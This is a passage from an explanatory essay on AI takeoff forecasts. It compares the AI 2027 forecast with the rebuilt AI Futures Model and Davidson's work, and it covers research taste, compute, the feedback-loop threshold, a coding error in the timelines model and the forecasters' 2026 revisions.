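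Growth in research compute seems to explain part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speedup. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for them, and that counting this compute brings AI's share below 50%. In one version of the calculation, progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI doubles labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. If compute stays fixed, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. The speedups that companies now report may therefore overstate what AI would achieve in the situation that AI 2027's forecast describes.

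Members of the AI 2027 team also think research compute matters a great deal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, about as long as the whole takeoff in the 2025 forecast.

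## The AI 2027 authors' rebuilt model and its slower takeoff

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the calculations behind AI 2027 with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It has much more in common with Davidson's 2023 model than they did, because it measures progress in effective compute, makes each further improvement in software harder to find, and lets the supply of computing power grow. Its median takeoff is longer than AI 2027's.

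This is a partial test of the explanation so far. If AI 2027's takeoff was short because of how it handled software and compute, handling them more as Davidson did should lengthen it, and it did. But the team changed several things at once, including how it estimates AI's research taste, which the 2023 model leaves out.

### How the loop works

Like Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy, the AI Futures Model treats better software as a saving of compute. It repeats the following loop:

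1. The effective compute of the company's best AI determines how much of the coding it can do and how good its research taste is.
2. Coding and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run. Multiplying this by research taste gives its research effort.
3. Research effort accumulates into a research stock.
4. A larger stock makes software more efficient, but each further gain takes more research than the last.
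5. Software efficiency times training compute gives the effective compute of the next AI.

Lifland told AXRP that the diminishing returns in the fourth step are similar to those in Davidson's model. He describes research effort as roughly the number of experiments, adjusted for quality. If research taste doubles, the company gets twice as much from each experiment, so its research effort doubles.

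Better coding speeds up research less than better research taste does, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. Lifland recalled that in the model, unlimited coding would make research only about 15 times as fast, because the company would still have a fixed amount of compute for experiments and would be no better at choosing them. The team therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from research taste.

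AI's research taste makes little difference at first, because the simulation averages the taste of everyone who chooses experiments, and AI starts by replacing the researchers with the weakest taste. Once AI has better taste than every human researcher, the average rises as fast as AI's taste improves.

The new model still gives AI a smaller role than Davidson's model does. Compute grows at a rate the forecasters project in advance, and AI can't speed up that growth by designing better chips or building factories.

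Some milestones have also changed. The simulation starts its takeoff at the automated coder (AC), which only has to replace the company's coders. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) now has to match the best human researcher's taste, but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. "Top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) comes shortly before superintelligence and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It is the closest counterpart to the end of Davidson's scale, though he required only the level of a human professional.

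### When better research taste is enough

The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for progress that keeps accelerating even if coding stops improving and the company gets no more chips. This happens if *M* is greater than beta (β). *M* is how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of research taste AI gains from each OOM of software efficiency, and β is how many OOMs the research stock has to grow to produce one OOM of efficiency.

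With Lifland's median inputs, *M* is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. When software becomes ten times as efficient, AI's research taste becomes about 1.8 times as valuable, which speeds up research by the same factor. But the company needs about 2.1 times as much research for the next tenfold improvement, so that improvement takes about 17% longer than the last.

The AI Futures Project reports the result for each doubling of the speedup that AI gives to research:

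> next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β/M − 1)

This is the formula used for *r*, the returns to software research, with *M*/β replacing *r*. With Lifland's median inputs, *M*/β is about 0.8, so each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes four months, the first five take 11 months in total at AI 2027's ratio. At the new ratio they take 30 months, and the fifth alone takes more than eight.

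The 0.7 is a rounded figure for a feedback loop that weakened during AI 2027's takeoff. The AI Futures Project says the old model used an *r* of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, both well below the 4 in the original forecast. The lower figures seem to be based on doublings of the whole progress multiplier, while the 4 was based on doublings in the value of the AI's own research. From SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), for example, the multiplier rises tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, while the research done so far grows from about 15 to 34 years' worth, or 1.2 doublings. Dividing 3.3 by 1.2 gives about 2.8. The same calculation from SIAR to superintelligence gives about 1.6.

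The new model's inputs are uncertain enough that its simulations fall on both sides of the threshold.

| Result with Lifland's inputs | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last | 38% |
| Doublings speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027 | 17% |
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than AI 2027's median | 38% |

The two 38% figures match by coincidence. A takeoff can finish within a year even if better taste alone can't keep it accelerating, because the company also gets more chips and better coders. At least half of the simulated takeoffs that match AI 2027's median have a weaker feedback loop than AI 2027 assumed.

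Lifland's inputs also make acceleration less likely than Davidson's recent work does. In about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, progress on a fixed stock of chips initially accelerates. The comparison is rough, because Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into extra AI workers, while the AI Futures Project counts only taste. But the forecasters behind AI 2027 no longer seem more optimistic than Davidson on this question about software.

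### Why the median takeoff is longer

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how quickly AI improves at research taste, and how quickly good ideas run out. The AI Futures Project says most of the change comes from the estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste.

It reached this conclusion by elimination. AI 2027 already had an explicit, survey-based estimate of the difference between the best and median researchers, and the new estimate is slightly higher. The new model also uses a fairly optimistic value for how quickly research produces better software. Neither would weaken the feedback loop, so the remaining explanation is how quickly AI's taste improves. This inference is reasonable, but rerunning the new model with AI 2027's implied value for that speed would test it more directly.

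AI 2027 left this speed implicit in its forecasters' guesses about how many years people would need to get from one milestone to the next. For the new model, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other areas, and assumed that its research taste would improve similarly.

Davidson considered the same kind of evidence in 2023, including the decades AI took to master chess and Go, but left open how much weight to give it. The new model includes such evidence in its central estimate, and its takeoff is slower as a result. But the estimate depends on which areas are good comparisons. Choosing experiments may be quite unlike the tasks for which long records exist, and AI now improves much faster than it did during most of those decades.

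Growing compute makes takeoff faster, so it can't explain the longer median. The AI Futures Project says that, with the same feedback loop, the new model produces a faster takeoff than the old one. Research taste must therefore have lengthened the median by more than growing compute shortened it. This supports the view that the original disagreement was mostly about software.

The new model also gives lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The AI Futures Project attributes this to growth in compute. That makes sense for very slow takeoffs, but it is harder to see how more chips could make very fast ones less likely. Elsewhere, the project says very fast takeoffs are less likely mainly because of its new method of estimating the feedback loop.

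### A separate mistake in the timelines model

AI 2027 had two quantitative models, one for when the superhuman coder would arrive and one for what would happen afterwards. While building the new model, the team found that the first of these had left out diminishing returns.

The timelines model assumed that if AI made software research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast for as long as it helped. But the extra research uses up the easy improvements sooner. As an extreme example, Lifland told AXRP that an AI that multiplied research speed by a million would transform the field today, but would make very little progress near the limits of what algorithms can do.

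The takeoff forecast didn't make this mistake, because its human-only times and multipliers describe the same stage of research.

The timelines model also had a programming error, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes in a later note. The code should have interpolated only the extra speed that AI adds, which is the multiplier minus 1, but it interpolated the whole multiplier. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier halfway there should be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error made the median arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

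The same shortcut would hardly have affected the takeoff forecast, because its multipliers are well above 1. Halfway between the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and the SAR's 25, interpolating the whole multiplier gives 11.2, and interpolating the extra speed gives 10.8.

With median inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the older model it replaced. The AI Futures Project divides the difference as follows:

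| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up progress less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Compute and the human workforce grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research depends on experiment compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other inputs, mostly about how AI's coding ability grows | 1 year |

These delays are about when takeoff starts. They don't show that it will be slow once it does.

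### How the forecasters adjust the results

Both main forecasters expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, respectively.

His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. A year might be long enough for these to make a substantial difference, and three years gives them more time. He also thinks companies with vast numbers of AI researchers would move toward research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model would probably make takeoff slower, but not by enough to outweigh these considerations.

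In the AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of about ten years, perhaps a little more. Kokotajlo's median at the end of 2025 was about a year and a half.

These figures aren't directly comparable with AI 2027's 13 months because they are measured from the automated coder, an earlier milestone than the superhuman coder. This probably also helps explain why Lifland's inputs give a 26% chance of a takeoff within a year of the automated coder, but a 38% chance of matching AI 2027's median when takeoff is measured from the superhuman coder.

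Subtracting the forecasters' median dates would also give the wrong takeoff length. Lifland told AXRP that his medians were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for TED-AI, about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because his forecasts have long tails, as do those for the steps in AI 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, says that Lifland expects the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model predicts, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. His judgment therefore shortens the gap between the model's two median dates by about three years, so his forecast of a two-year takeoff rests in large part on that judgment rather than on the simulation.

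Kokotajlo called the model the best available account of how AI might automate AI research, but said he trusted it less for takeoff speeds than for dates. He thought deciding how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than measuring the inputs, and didn't expect much evidence about it in 2026. Among other things, he still wanted to examine whether steps that must happen in sequence could slow research, since the model assumed experiment compute would be the bottleneck.

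### Revisions in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI agents had improved at coding faster than either expected. Small changes to Kokotajlo's other inputs also made his forecast takeoff slightly faster. Lifland's dates in the AXRP interview predate this update.

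In August, the AI Futures Project changed how the simulation turns better algorithms into better AI. Previously, the simulated AI benefited from each software improvement immediately. The revised model includes the training run that the company needs before it can use the improvement. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The change partly addresses the objection that AI can't improve itself faster than companies can train new versions.

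In the same update, Lifland concluded that AI's research taste was improving faster than he had thought, based on unpublished results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI on this skill. Preliminary results suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts on P-Zero's tasks, although these tasks have checkable answers.

Lifland's changes look small, but they bring his median close to the threshold for acceleration. The last column below shows the result of the December formula using each forecaster's estimates and Lifland's values for the other inputs.

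| Forecaster | Speed at which AI's taste improves (model's units) | Value of the best researcher's taste compared with the median | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7× | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4× | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35× | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4× | 0.89 |

This is a rough calculation, since the forecasters also disagree about other inputs and the August model works somewhat differently. But it shows that small differences in the estimates can change the answer. Better taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating under Kokotajlo's estimates or those of his colleague Halstead, but it falls just short under Lifland's. Nobody has measured research taste well enough to say whose estimates are right.

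All three still adjust the model's takeoff by hand. Halstead thinks accounting for AI's work on hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so in most simulations he caps the time from the automated coder to TED-AI at ten, five or two years. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because real research has many more steps than the model does and some may be impossible to speed up.

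The August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. The team had not previously made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing down on purpose. In the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay it by ten years. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, so the 2030 date shouldn't count as a new median.

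### Early coding automation still goes with a fast takeoff

The longer median includes simulations in which AI automates coding at any date, so a fairer comparison with AI 2027 uses only those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. These are about twice as likely as simulations in general to have a feedback loop as strong as AI 2027's.

Some inputs make AI more useful to researchers both before and after it automates coding, so they make takeoff start earlier and take less time. A later takeoff also gets less help from growth in compute, which Lifland expects to slow considerably in the 2030s. With one set of inputs, the simulated takeoff takes 2.7 years, but delaying the automated coder until about 2040 lengthens it to more than four years.

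Uncertainty about when coding will be automated therefore affects the takeoff forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the rebuilt model for depending too heavily on how the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, will grow. Changing one assumption about this growth can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model avoids this dependence but doesn't forecast takeoff, because it doesn't separate research taste from coding.

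The August update reduced this dependence by adding two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project also judged that AI was progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* story. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, early enough for the faster simulations to be relevant.
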